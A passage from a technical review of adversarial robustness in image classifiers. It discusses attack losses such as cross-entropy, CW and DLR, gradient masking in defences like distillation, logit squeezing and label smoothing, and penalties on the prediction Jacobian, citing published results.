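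Croce and Hein ran APGD with all three losses on 43 published models trained for L∞ robustness. APGD starts with steps of 2ε. At preset checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stopped improving, then continues from the best point so far. The average robust accuracy was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with CW and 48.53% with DLR. The best of the fixed-step versions gave 54.84%, 50.42% and 50.47%. The choice of loss mattered more than the step-size rule. Switching from cross-entropy to DLR under APGD lowered the measured robust accuracy by about 5.5 points, whereas the automatic steps lowered it by less than two points for any loss.

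Most of these models were not badly saturated. Under APGD, a standard adversarially trained network by Madry and colleagues kept 44.75% accuracy with cross-entropy and 44.28% with targeted DLR. At the other extreme, a network by Pang and colleagues kept 89.48% with cross-entropy and 0.00% with targeted DLR. The results with CW and DLR were closer, but CW left accuracy up to 21 points higher than DLR on some models, and never more than five points lower on any.

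Cross-entropy is still useful against classifiers that add randomness to their predictions, where attacking with it worked better than the other attacks Croce and Hein tried. They explain that raising this loss lowers the classifier's confidence in the true class, which helps when an input that is misclassified once might be classified correctly on the next run.

### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation, the masking defence from the first section, works by inflating the logits. As Katzir and Elovici describe it, a first network learns the true labels with its logits divided by a temperature T, for example 30, before the softmax. A second network with the same architecture then learns to reproduce the first one's probabilities at the same temperature. To make confident predictions despite the division, it has to produce logits roughly T times larger than usual. After training, the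 defender sets the temperature back to 1 and the logits stay large, similar to multiplying the logits in the worked example by 30.

The defence stopped every attack known at the time. Carlini and Wagner then designed an attack that works on the logits directly, which is usually credited with breaking distillation. Katzir and Elovici show that a targeted version of FGSM is enough. This attack lowers the cross-entropy for a chosen wrong class t instead of raising the loss for the true class. Its loss factor is the probability vector minus the one-hot vector of t. If the network assigns nearly all the probability to class y, this factor has an entry of about +1 at y and −1 at t, so the gradient is close to ∇z_y − ∇z_t. In the example with logits ten times larger, targeting class 2 gives a gradient of (20, −10), with an L1 norm of 30, compared with 0.000009 for the untargeted attack on the same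 classifier.

Katzir and Elovici conclude that distillation is highly effective against untargeted attacks and unsuitable against targeted ones. But an untargeted attack can avoid the saturated softmax just as well by using the CW or DLR loss, so the loss matters more than whether the attack has a target. Katzir and Elovici also argue that targeted attacks rely on the same gradients as training, so blocking these attacks would make a network unable to learn. This argument applies to defences that try to remove the gradient, but not to adversarial training, which leaves the gradient usable and makes the classifier's decisions less sensitive to small perturbations.

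### Instance-reweighted adversarial training

A different problem with the scale of the logits appeared in 2021 with geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training (GAIRAT), which gives more weight in the loss to training images near the decision boundary. It treats an image as closer to the boundary if fewer PGD steps are needed to make the network misclassify it. The GAIRAT paper reported 53.76% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD, compared with 46.73% for standard adversarial training.

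Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, retrained GAIRAT on the CIFAR-10 training images alone. They attacked it with PGD while multiplying its logits by constants between 0.01 and 100. A factor of 10 cut its robust accuracy to 43.89%, below that of standard adversarial training. The same factor made PGD weaker against the model trained with standard adversarial training, which then scored 52.61%. At the original logit scale, taking more PGD steps hardly lowered GAIRAT's accuracy, even with 200 small steps.

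Overconfidence is an unlikely cause, although Hitaj and colleagues describe this as restoring the gradients. Attacking an overconfident model requires smaller logits, as in Croce and Hein's experiment, but here larger ones helped. A likelier explanation is that the logits were too close together. The gradient can be written as a sum over the wrong classes with weights p_k, so when the logits are close, it averages over many classes with similar weights. Multiplying the logits concentrates the weight on the wrong class with the largest logit, which brings the gradient's direction closer to that of the margin-loss gradient. In the worked example, dividing the logits by 10 gives a gradient in the direction (−4.7, 0.2), while multiplying them by 10 gives (−2, 1), which is the margin-loss direction. On this reading, the direction of GAIRAT's loss factor, not its length, weakened the attack.

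GAIRAT still provided some robustness, since 44% is far from zero. A version trained with additional images had kept 59% accuracy under AutoAttack. But Croce and Hein had already measured 59.53% for an earlier model that used such images without reweighting, which suggests the reweighting contributed little. Hitaj and colleagues had not yet run AutoAttack on their retrained model.

### Imbalanced gradients and discontinuous outputs

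The CW loss has a loss factor of constant length, but attacks that use it can still fail because of the Jacobian. Its gradient is ∇z_k − ∇z_y, where k is the strongest rival class. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, describe one such failure, in which one of these two terms is much larger than the other and points in a worse direction for the attack.

Their toy example has one input, at x = 0, which an attacker can move by up to 2. Moving right lowers the true class's logit steeply and the rival class's logit gently, so the margin gradient points right, but at x = 2 the true class is still ahead. Moving left would have worked, because the rival's logit rises enough there to overtake the true class's. The gradient at x = 0 is accurate and not small, but the slopes change within the bound.

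Ma and colleagues respond with a two-stage attack. For the first 20 of 100 steps, it changes only one logit, either raising the rival class's or lowering the true class's, and alternates between the two across restarts. The remaining 80 steps use the full margin. They tested the attack on 17 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models. For six of them, it gave a robust accuracy at least two points lower than the best of four existing untargeted attacks did. One of the six was trained with "sensible" adversarial training, which stops perturbing a training image once its loss reaches a threshold. Its accuracy was 60.61% under PGD, 50.54% under APGD with the DLR loss, and 39.91% under the two-stage attack. For a standard adversarially trained model, accuracy under the new attack was less than a point lower than under PGD. Ma and colleagues identify label smoothing, which trains on softened labels,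 as one major cause of the imbalance.

Ma and colleagues measure the imbalance over the pixels where the two terms have opposite signs. They add up the absolute margin gradient over the pixels where the rival's term is larger, do the same for the true class's term, and divide the larger total by the smaller. This ratio is flawed because adding the same function of the input to every logit can change it, even though shift invariance leaves the margin gradient and every decision unchanged. Ma and colleagues warn against using the ratio as a measure of robustness. One model in their comparison had a higher ratio than the "sensible" model but was 11 points more robust.

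AutoAttack already detects most of the false robustness that imbalanced gradients cause. It lowered the "sensible" model's accuracy to 34.19%, and an ensemble that included the two-stage attack lowered it to 33.84%. Across all 17 models, that ensemble lowered accuracy by at most 0.40 points more than AutoAttack did. Trying many target classes seems to have much the same effect as separating the two terms, because each target gives the attack a different starting direction.

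The Jacobian is even less useful when the network is discontinuous. Croce and Hein tested a defence by Xiao and colleagues whose outputs jump as the input changes. APGD left 39.99% accuracy with cross-entropy and 32.34% with targeted DLR, so a better loss factor helped only somewhat. Square Attack left 20.44%, and a longer run on 500 images left 8.0%.

### Classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

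Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, and RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses it to rank them. New papers still sometimes lead with results from plain PGD. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Singelée and colleagues, 2026) reports that a six-layer CIFAR-10 network trained by reinforcement learning kept 55.77% accuracy under PGD, compared with 5.00% for the same network after ordinary supervised training. Clean accuracy was 88.50% with reinforcement learning and 90.74% with supervised training.

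In this training method, the network guesses a class and receives a reward of 1 if the guess is right. Half the time it draws the guess from its own probabilities, and otherwise it picks a class uniformly at random. A wrong guess contributes nothing to the loss, so on average each update is a cross-entropy update multiplied by the chance of guessing right. With ten classes, that chance lies between 0.05 and 0.55. Training took 2,000 passes through the data instead of 100.

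Zou and colleagues attribute the result to smaller and less stable input gradients. The average gradient norm on CIFAR-10 was only slightly lower with reinforcement learning (1.95) than without it (2.16), but the difference was larger along the path of the attack, where the norms were about 0.1 and 0.6. Successive gradients had a cosine similarity of about −0.2 with reinforcement learning and 0.8 without it, so the attack on the reinforcement-learning model kept reversing direction.

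The small norms are a weak explanation, because the paper's PGD attack divides each gradient by its length, so its steps are equally long against either model. The reversals matter more, but they can also mean that the attack's fixed steps are so long that they keep overshooting. This reading fits the results of APGD with cross-entropy, which follows the same kind of gradient but shortens its steps when progress stalls. It reduced accuracy to 16.71% with reinforcement learning and 15.42% without.

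Zou and colleagues ran Square Attack, the gradient-free attack that comes last in AutoAttack, and it removed the remaining advantage, leaving accuracies of 11.96% and 11.6%. The scores for the two preceding attacks are identical in every row, so these figures are probably cumulative, meaning that Square Attack was run only on images that had survived the other attacks. It is therefore hard to tell how Square Attack would have done by itself, but the two models were about equally fragile after the full set of attacks.

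Other results in the paper are consistent with this. Under L∞ PGD with a bound of 8/255, the accuracies were 15.76% and 13.35%. Adversarial examples made for the supervised model reduced the reinforcement-learning model's accuracy to 8.29%. At least 80% of the test images therefore had an adversarial example within the bound, although PGD on the model itself had lowered accuracy by only 33 points. This is gradient masking by definition, and Zou and colleagues say that their training leaves the adversarial regions in place.

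The main test also used an L2 bound of 7.0, 14 times the bound of 0.5 in Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10 tests. An ordinary ResNet-18 with no defence kept 46.08% accuracy under this attack. Zou and colleagues attribute this to the architecture's smoother representations, but at such a large bound a weak attack seems the better explanation.

The evidence is stronger for their combination of reinforcement learning with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 32.41%, compared with 19.55% for supervised adversarial training, and it also did better against adversarial examples made for the supervised model. The lead was only about one point on CIFAR-100 and on ImageNet-100, a set of larger photographs in 100 classes. On ImageNet-100, its clean accuracy was also 12 points lower. The reinforcement-learning version trained for far longer, so some of its lead may come from seeing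 many more adversarial examples. Zou and colleagues left testing it with attacks designed specifically for such models to future work.

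## Label smoothing and logit squeezing

Overconfident classifiers have large logits and a tiny loss factor, so an obvious response is to keep the logits small during training. In *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019) asked whether small logits could replace adversarial training. This would save training time, since they estimate that adversarial training with strong attacks can take 10 to 100 times as long as standard training. They start from a linear estimate of how far an attacker has to move an image to change its class.

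### The logit gap divided by the gradient gap

Suppose the logits are linear in the input near x. A perturbation δ lets a rival class k overtake the true class y when

z_y + δᵀ∇z_y < z_k + δᵀ∇z_k

or, after rearranging, when the logit gap z_y − z_k is smaller than δᵀ(∇z_k − ∇z_y). Under an L∞ bound of ε, the dual-norm rule limits that product to ε times the L1 norm of the gradient difference. The smallest perturbation that reaches class k therefore has size

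ε_k = (z_y − z_k) / ‖∇z_y − ∇z_k‖₁

which is the logit gap divided by the gradient gap. The estimate for the image is the smallest ε_k over all rivals.

In the worked example, the logit gap to class 2 is 1.5 and the gradient gap is 3, so ε_2 = 0.5. For class 3, the gaps are 3.5 and 4, so ε_3 = 0.875. Multiplying all the logits by 10 multiplies every gap by 10, so both ratios stay the same, even though the cross-entropy gradient shrinks by a factor of more than 60,000. The ratio contains no loss factor, so overconfidence cannot distort it.

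Shafahi and colleagues list three ways to raise the ratio: widen the logit gap, shrink the gradients of the logits, or align those gradients so that an attacker cannot lower the true class's logit without also lowering the other classes' logits. A wider gap helps only if the gradients do not grow with it. In the example, adding 1.5 to the logit of class 1 doubles ε_2 to 1 for this input but also moves the boundary closer to every input of class 2.

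The other two ways are hard to tell apart. Shafahi and colleagues measure alignment by the cosine between logit gradients, which is 0 for classes 1 and 2 in the example. Adding (10, 10) to every row of the weight matrix raises the cosine to 0.99 and makes both gradients more than seven times as long, but leaves the ratio and every decision unchanged.

### Predicted and measured accuracy

Shafahi and colleagues, like Seguin and colleagues, found that adversarial training narrows the logit gap. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 it shrank the gradient gap much more, so the ratio of the logit gap to the gradient gap rose. These measurements confirm that the robustness comes from the Jacobian. Shafahi and colleagues attribute the narrower logit gap to the cross-entropy loss, because a network makes more mistakes under attack and confident mistakes incur a high loss.

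If the linear estimate were exact, the share of test images with a ratio above ε would equal the robust accuracy. Shafahi and colleagues compared the two:

| Model | Predicted from the ratio | Measured, cross-entropy attack | Measured, CW attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training, ε = 8/255 | 0.0% | 13.33% | 10.64% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training, ε = 8/255 | 54.97% | 56.22% | 55.57% |
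| MNIST, ordinary training, ε = 0.3 | 0.0% | 7.05% | 0.23% |
| MNIST, adversarial training, ε = 0.3 | 56.73% | 95.25% | 95.41% |

The prediction for the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model closely matched its accuracy under a one-step attack. Under 20-step PGD, however, the same model kept 45.84% accuracy with cross-entropy, nine points below the prediction. So the gradients change somewhat even within this small bound, in a way that helps the attacker.

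On MNIST the estimate is instead too small for many images, because their logit gap must close more slowly than the gradients at the clean image predict. The bound of 0.3 is almost a third of the pixel range, and the clean gradients are unreliable that far from the image. A weak attack cannot explain the mismatch, since the adversarially trained model kept 93.20% accuracy even under 40-step PGD. The ratio is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the perturbation an attacker needs.

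### How the two regularisers change the loss factor

Adversarial training produces small logit gaps and small gradient gaps. Shafahi and colleagues suspected that the two are linked, and that forcing the logits to be small might shrink the gradients too.

Label smoothing replaces the one-hot label y with a softer target, (1 − α)y + α/K, where K is the number of classes. The loss factor in training becomes p minus this target, so it is zero when the network's probabilities match the target. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the target probabilities are 0.91 for the true class and 0.01 for each of the others, which corresponds to a logit gap of log 91 ≈ 4.5. With α = 0.95, the largest value Shafahi and colleagues tried, the probabilities are 0.145 and 0.095, and the gap is only 0.42.

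Goibert and Dohmatob (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, show that label smoothing is the same as adding a linear penalty on logit differences to ordinary cross-entropy. For the target above, the penalty is α times the gap between the true class's logit and the average logit. Ordinary cross-entropy keeps falling as this gap widens, but more slowly as confidence grows. The penalty rises at a constant rate, so the total loss is lowest at a finite gap. For two classes, *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (2026) rewrites the smoothed loss with a convex penalty that is smallest when the two logits are equal.

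Logit squeezing penalises the logits directly. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, introduced it, and the version used by Shafahi and colleagues adds β‖Z‖ to the loss, where Z contains the logits of a whole mini-batch and ‖Z‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares. Setting the derivative with respect to one image's logits z to zero gives

p − y = −βz / ‖Z‖

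With logit squeezing, the cross-entropy loss factor p − y therefore remains nonzero at the optimum. The entries of p − y sum to zero, so the logits at the optimum do too. Label smoothing does not constrain the sum of the logits, because adding a constant to every logit does not change the probabilities.

The loss factor is also large for an attacker who uses cross-entropy with the true label. At the label-smoothing optimum with α = 0.95, the absolute values of its entries add up to 1.71, out of a maximum of 2. But all the wrong classes have the same probability, so the input gradient is α times the gradient of the average logit minus the true class's logit. It points toward the wrong classes in general rather than toward the one that is easiest to reach.

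Neither regulariser directly limits the Jacobian, and a smaller logit gap makes the classifier easier to fool unless the gradient gap shrinks by at least the same factor. In the linear estimate, a classifier with a logit gap of 4.5 can withstand an L∞ perturbation of 8/255 with a gradient gap of up to about 144, but with a logit gap of 0.42 the limit falls to about 13.

### Why the method needed Gaussian noise

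In the MNIST experiments of Shafahi and colleagues, networks trained with label smoothing alone had 0.00% accuracy under 40-step PGD at every strength tested, and so did a network trained with logit squeezing alone. Smoothing reduced the gradient gap, but it also reduced the logit gap, which cancelled the benefit. One would expect this if a network meets the softer targets mostly by scaling its logits down.

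Adding Gaussian noise to the training images made both regularisers more effective. On MNIST, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 gave about 11% accuracy under PGD by itself, 78.35% with label smoothing at α = 0.75, and 79.13% with logit squeezing. Shafahi and colleagues argue that the regularisers constrain the network only at the training images, whereas noise extends the constraint to the surrounding inputs. If the logits have to stay near fixed values at many points around an image, they cannot change quickly between those points, which limits the Jacobian.

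However, random noise is a much weaker test of the Jacobian than an attack is. If g is the difference between two logit gradients, noise with standard deviation σ typically changes the logit gap by σ‖g‖₂, while an L∞ attack changes it by ε‖g‖₁. On MNIST's 784 pixels, the L1 norm is at most 28 times the L2 norm. With σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.3, the attack can change the gap up to about 17 times as much as typical noise does, so a network that is stable under its training noise can still be vulnerable to attack.

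### The CIFAR-10 result

The headline result came from a large residual network with logit squeezing (β = 10) and noise of standard deviation 30 on the 0–255 pixel scale. Under 20-step PGD with ε = 8/255, it kept 52.30% accuracy with the cross-entropy loss and 49.73% with the CW loss. The adversarially trained model of Madry and colleagues kept 45.84% and 46.90%, respectively. These results are the basis for the claim of about 50% against about 47%. Clean accuracy was also higher, 90.49% compared with 87.25%.

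Shafahi and colleagues checked for gradient masking. Nine random restarts reduced accuracy under the cross-entropy attack only to 49.86%, an attack with no effective bound reduced accuracy to zero, and the loss looked smooth around eight test images. But increasing the number of PGD steps from 20 to 1,000 lowered accuracy under the CW attack from 49.73% to 40.94%, and they concede that their model is less robust than the adversarially trained one under such strong attacks. Their model still had the advantage in speed, clean accuracy and resistance to weaker attacks.

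Another warning sign is that their label-smoothed networks were much less accurate under PGD with the CW loss than with cross-entropy. A network with α = 0.95 and the same noise had 53.93% accuracy with cross-entropy but 40.68% with CW. With more noise and longer training, the figures were 46.82% and 19.27%. The averaging over wrong classes described above would produce this gap, because CW always targets the highest-scoring wrong class. For the adversarially trained model, the two losses gave nearly the same accuracy.

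### Stronger attacks on logit pairing and squeezing

Logit squeezing grew out of logit pairing, which penalises the distance between the logits of two images. In 2018, Kannan and colleagues proposed adversarial logit pairing, which pairs each image with its own adversarial version, and clean logit pairing, which pairs random training images. They included clean pairing only as a control, but it worked surprisingly well. They suspected that it was simply making the logits smaller, so they tested squeezing to find out. With Gaussian noise, squeezing reached 86.4% accuracy on MNIST under 40-step PGD, compared with 93.2% for adversarial training.

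On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9% accuracy for adversarial logit pairing under targeted attacks with ε = 16/255, up from 3.9% for adversarial training. Their attacks took at most ten steps. *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps on the released model. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the attack produced the chosen wrong class 98.6% of the time. However, Kannan and colleagues said their published numbers came from different models, which they had not released.

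Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, trained their own models, using Gaussian noise for squeezing and clean pairing. They then searched for the most damaging PGD settings and restarted the attack up to 10,000 times on MNIST and 100 times on CIFAR-10:

| Training method | MNIST, default PGD | MNIST, strongest PGD | CIFAR-10, default PGD | CIFAR-10, strongest PGD |
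|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 4.1% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 5.0% | 27.0% | 1.7% |
| Adversarial logit pairing, without adversarial training | 96.0% | 88.9% | 23.6% | 10.7% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 88.0% | 16.0% | 6.7% |

The bounds were 0.3 on MNIST and 16/255 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, squeezing looked far better than adversarial training under the default attack but was clearly worse under the strongest one. The squeezed MNIST model still had 54.1% accuracy under SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from loss values instead of computing them, so the failure of a gradient-free attack doesn't prove robustness either.

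This masking differs from that of an overconfident classifier. Mosbach and colleagues found many local maxima in the loss around the training images, and an attack can stop at the nearest one before it reaches a misclassified point. The loss factor is not tiny in this case, so the masking comes from a Jacobian that varies within the perturbation bound. Adversarial logit pairing was more robust, presumably because it penalises the change in the logits under an actual attack.

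These experiments do not settle whether Shafahi and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 model is robust, because that model was larger, used about twice as much noise and faced a bound half as large. Lee, Bae and Yoon address that model's recipe more directly in *Gradient Masking of Label Smoothing in Adversarial Robustness* (2021) and conclude that Gaussian noise with label smoothing does not increase robustness. In their evaluation, the performance of some falsely robust models dropped by up to 32%. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) covers label smoothing in general and likewise reports that it defeats most gradient-based attacks but does not provide stable robustness.

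### Logit distributions after adversarial training

Adversarially trained networks do have small logits, but Seguin and colleagues show that average size is only a small part of what distinguishes their logits. On CIFAR-10 test images, the logit gaps of these networks peak near zero and have a long tail of larger values. Images in the tail are much more likely to survive an attack. In ordinary networks, the gap has almost no value for predicting which images are robust.

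Label smoothing works against this pattern because it sets the same target gap for every training image. *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (Xia et al., 2025) also finds that label smoothing suppresses the largest logit more when the prediction is likely to be correct. An adversarially trained network needs its large gaps for the images it can classify robustly.

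Seguin and colleagues then tested which features of the logits matter. They trained new networks, on clean images only, to reproduce the logits of an adversarially trained teacher. These students reached 30.4% accuracy under the first two AutoAttack attacks, compared with 41.5% for the teacher. When Seguin and colleagues kept the teacher's top logit for each image and shuffled the rest, the students' accuracy fell to 13.3%, and to 0.1% when they also corrected the teacher's mistakes.

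One variant combined the robust teacher's logit values with an ordinary network's class ranking. Its students matched the teacher's distribution of logits and gaps exactly, but their accuracy under attack was 0.00%. Training on outputs alone can therefore transfer robustness, but only if the outputs record which images resemble which classes. A uniform penalty on logit size does not provide this information, and Seguin and colleagues think simple logit regularisers are unlikely to make a network robust.

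Softer labels help when added to adversarial training. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) describes several methods that use them to raise robust accuracy and limit its decline late in training, often with a second network supplying the labels. It says there is still no unified explanation of why they work.

### The ratio as a diagnostic

The ratio of the two gaps is more useful than the defence it inspired. If a cross-entropy attack fails on images whose ratio is well below ε, the loss factor is a likely cause, and the attacker should switch to a margin loss. If multi-step PGD succeeds on many images whose ratio is above ε, the gradients must change within the bound. Shafahi and colleagues observed this second case. Training with less noise gave larger ratios and better accuracy under FGSM, but training with more noise gave better accuracy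 under PGD. Choosing the model with the largest ratio would therefore have favoured one less robust to PGD, the stronger attack.

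## Penalties on the prediction Jacobian

Logit squeezing limits the size of the logits, but the Jacobian can still be large. A more direct approach is to add a measure of the Jacobian's size to the training loss, which encourages the network to fit the labels with outputs that change slowly around each training image.

### Growth with the number of pixels

Take a single output connected to d pixels. Standard initialisation gives the weights mean zero and a variance proportional to 1/d, which keeps the output at the same typical size for any number of pixels. Each entry of the output's input gradient then has a typical size of 1/√d, so the L_q norm of the gradient is about

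(d · d^(−q/2))^(1/q) = d^(1/q − 1/2)

The L2 norm of the input gradient does not depend on the input dimension d, but the L1 norm, which determines the damage from an L∞ attack, grows as √d. Goodfellow and colleagues' estimate, εmn, grows in proportion to the number of weights n only if the average weight size m stays fixed. Initialisation instead makes m shrink as 1/√n.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove the same scaling for fully connected and convolutional deep ReLU networks at initialisation. They assume that the weights have mean zero and a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to their unit, and that they are independent between layers and uncorrelated within a unit. They also assume that each ReLU is off half the time regardless of the weights, and that all pixels have the same pattern of connections to the output. A logit's gradient with respect to a pixel is a sum over all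 paths from that pixel to the logit, and the initialisation exactly offsets the number of paths. The scaling therefore depends only on d, not on the network's depth or width. The proof does not cover residual networks.

These assumptions fail once training starts, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the scaling on trained networks. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained networks with the same number of weights at each size. The average L1 norm of the loss gradient on test images still grew in proportion to √d, which increases eightfold from the smallest size to the largest, while clean accuracy stayed the same. PGD training reduced this growth and eventually removed it, but by then clean accuracy had started to fall. The attacks changed each pixel by at most 0.08% of its range, so the experiment provides little evidence about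 robustness at the usual bounds.

The growth can be avoided. A network that averaged each block of copied pixels would have the same L1 gradient norm at every image size, and PGD training seems to have a similar effect. After PGD training, the trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability no longer depended on image size.

During training, gradient norms fell on the training images but rose on the test images, which is more worrying for penalties. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that networks return to their initial gradient behaviour away from the training points. Some of the difference probably comes from the loss factor, which shrinks on images the network has fitted. But a penalty computed only at training images could miss a large Jacobian elsewhere.

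### The Frobenius norm

The squared Frobenius norm of J is the sum of the squares of all its entries:

‖J‖_F² = Σ_k ‖∇z_k‖₂²

Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, first train a network normally and then continue with a penalty on this norm. They start from the ratio of logit gap to gradient gap, which estimates the distance to the decision boundary. The L2 gradient gap between two classes is at most √2‖J‖_F, so to first order

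distance ≥ (smallest logit gap) / (√2‖J‖_F)

In the worked example, ‖J‖_F = √7 ≈ 2.65 and the bound is 0.40, while the true L2 distance is 0.67. Adding (10, 10) to every row of the weight matrix raises the norm to 25 and lowers the bound to 0.04 without changing any decision.

The cross-Lipschitz penalty, which Hein and Andriushchenko had proposed earlier, ignores such shared gradients. It adds up the squared gradient gaps over all pairs of classes. With K classes and ḡ for the average row of J, this sum is

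Σ_{j,k} ‖∇z_j − ∇z_k‖₂² = 2K(‖J‖_F² − K‖ḡ‖₂²)

Subtracting the average row of the last weight matrix from each of its rows makes ḡ zero without changing any probability. This lowers the Frobenius penalty, and once ḡ is zero the two penalties differ only by a constant factor of 2K.

Jakubovitz and Giryes nevertheless found a clear difference. The table gives the average size of the perturbation that the DeepFool attack needed, as a percentage of the image's L2 norm. DeepFool treats the decision boundaries as flat, steps to the nearest one and repeats until the predicted class changes.

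| Training method | MNIST, clean accuracy | MNIST, perturbation size | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | CIFAR-10, perturbation size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99.08% | 20.67% | 88.79% | 1.21% |
| Adversarial training | 99.03% | 22.38% | 88.88% | 1.23% |
| Cross-Lipschitz penalty | 98.64% | 29.03% | 88.91% | 2.08% |
| Frobenius penalty | 98.44% | 34.24% | 89.16% | 3.42% |
| Frobenius penalty and adversarial training | 98.00% | 36.29% | 88.49% | 6.03% |

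Given the identity above, much of the gap between the penalties may come from differences in their strength. The comparison with adversarial training is also weak, because the version used barely changed the CIFAR-10 result. The other attacks were FGSM and JSMA, which changes one influential pixel at a time. Without PGD or a similarly strong attack, these experiments cannot show how robust the networks were.

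### The random-projection estimator

Computing ‖J‖_F exactly takes one backward pass per class, because each pass gives one row of J. That is impractical for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, estimate the squared norm from a single pass instead:

1. For each image in the mini-batch, draw K numbers from a normal distribution and divide them by their joint length. This gives a random unit vector v with one entry per class.
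2. Multiply each logit by the matching entry of v and add up the results to get the single number vᵀz.
3. Backpropagate this number to the input, which gives the vector Jᵀv.
4. Multiply the squared length of Jᵀv by K and average over the mini-batch.
5. Multiply by λ/2, add the result to the training loss and differentiate with respect to the weights. This second backward pass through a gradient is double backpropagation.

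The estimate is correct on average because v is equally likely to point in any direction. The average of vvᵀ is therefore the identity matrix divided by K, and the factor K in step 4 cancels the division. In the worked example, the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) give estimates of 12, 3 and 6, whose average is the exact value of 7.

A single estimate is noisy. Hoffman and colleagues show that its variance is at most 2(K − 1)/(K + 2) times the square of the true value. With ten classes, the standard deviation can reach 1.22 times the true value. But the errors largely cancel across a mini-batch, and for 100 images with similar norms the relative error is at most about 12%. On MNIST, training with one random vector per image gave nearly the same accuracy and Jacobian norm as the exact penalty. Training took about 1.3 times as long as without a penalty, and about twice as long for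 a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Varga and colleagues proposed this estimator earlier, in 2017, but did not analyse its error or test it against attacks.

Hoffman and colleagues report that the penalty made MNIST networks more robust than adversarial training did, under both PGD and an attack by Carlini and Wagner. However, their adversarial training used single FGSM steps of at most 0.01, while the usual MNIST bound is 0.3. On CIFAR-10, combining the penalty with adversarial training gave mixed results under PGD. The Carlini–Wagner attack was the strongest they used, but on some images it failed to fool the ResNet-18 however large a perturbation they allowed. An attack without a bound should eventually succeed on every image, and Hoffman and colleagues say they had not tuned this one carefully, so these results probably overstate the network's robustness.

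### A small Jacobian without a margin

Dividing all the logits by 10 divides ‖J‖_F by 10 and leaves every decision unchanged. Training can therefore reduce the penalty simply by shrinking the logits. In the worked example with λ = 0.01, the penalised loss is lowest when the weights are about 1.7 times the original ones. If training started from the overconfident version, with weights ten times the original, rescaling alone would cut the Jacobian norm by a factor of six without making the classifier any more robust. (It would at least undo the gradient masking.)

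The penalty can still favour robust networks because it counteracts cross-entropy, which favours large logit gaps. If two networks have the same logit gaps, the one with half the Jacobian norm has a quarter of the penalty. The total loss is therefore lower for networks with a higher ratio of logit gap to Jacobian norm.

Both effects seem to occur in the reported experiments. In the MNIST experiments by Hoffman and colleagues, the penalty cut the average Jacobian norm from 32.9 to 1.1, a factor of 30, with no loss of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the norm fell from 115.1 to 4.0 and clean accuracy from 76.8% to 75.4%. Yet they report that the penalty can typically only double the distance to a misclassified image before clean accuracy suffers much. If the logit gaps had stayed the same, a thirty-fold smaller Jacobian should have increased this distance far more. Similarly, in the MNIST experiments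 by Jakubovitz and Giryes, the norm shrank by a factor of 4.4, but DeepFool's perturbations grew only by a factor of 1.7.

Ordinary weight decay alone reduced the Jacobian norm on MNIST to 4.6. The norm is therefore a poor measure of robustness unless reported with the logit gaps.

### The operator norm and adversarial training

The Frobenius norm counts every input direction, but an attacker needs only the worst one. The operator norm measures how much a perturbation in that direction can change the logits:

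‖J‖_{p,q} = max over ‖v‖_p = 1 of ‖Jv‖_q

For p = q = 2 this is the largest singular value of J. A Jacobian with ten singular values of 1 gets the same Frobenius penalty as one whose only nonzero singular value is 3.16, but an L2 attacker can change the logits about three times as much in the second case.

Roth and colleagues show that a form of adversarial training penalises exactly this norm. The attacker looks for the perturbation that moves the logits furthest from their clean values, measured in the L_q norm, and training adds this distance to the ordinary loss. As long as a ReLU network stays within one linear region, the logits change by Jδ, so

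max over ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε of ‖z(x + δ) − z(x)‖_q = ε‖J‖_{p,q}

The penalty depends on the data because the Jacobian J is evaluated at each training image. An older method by Yoshida and Miyato instead penalises the largest singular value of each weight matrix. The product of these values bounds the Jacobian's largest singular value at every input, but the bound can be very loose. The bound must also hold in the regions between classes, where even an ideal robust classifier changes sharply.

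For p = q = 2, the power method finds the worst direction. Starting from a random v, it computes Jv, scales the result to length 1, multiplies it by Jᵀ, scales again and repeats. PGD makes the same kind of passes through the network, and its updates become those of the power method as the step size goes to infinity. A direct penalty on the largest singular value therefore takes as much computation as PGD training. Roth and colleagues report that the penalty also makes networks much more linear around the data, as adversarial training does.

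The equivalence is exact only if the perturbation crosses no ReLU switching point and the attack finds the true maximum. It also requires a loss on the distance between logits. Standard adversarial training instead uses cross-entropy, whose first-order term also depends on the label through the loss factor.

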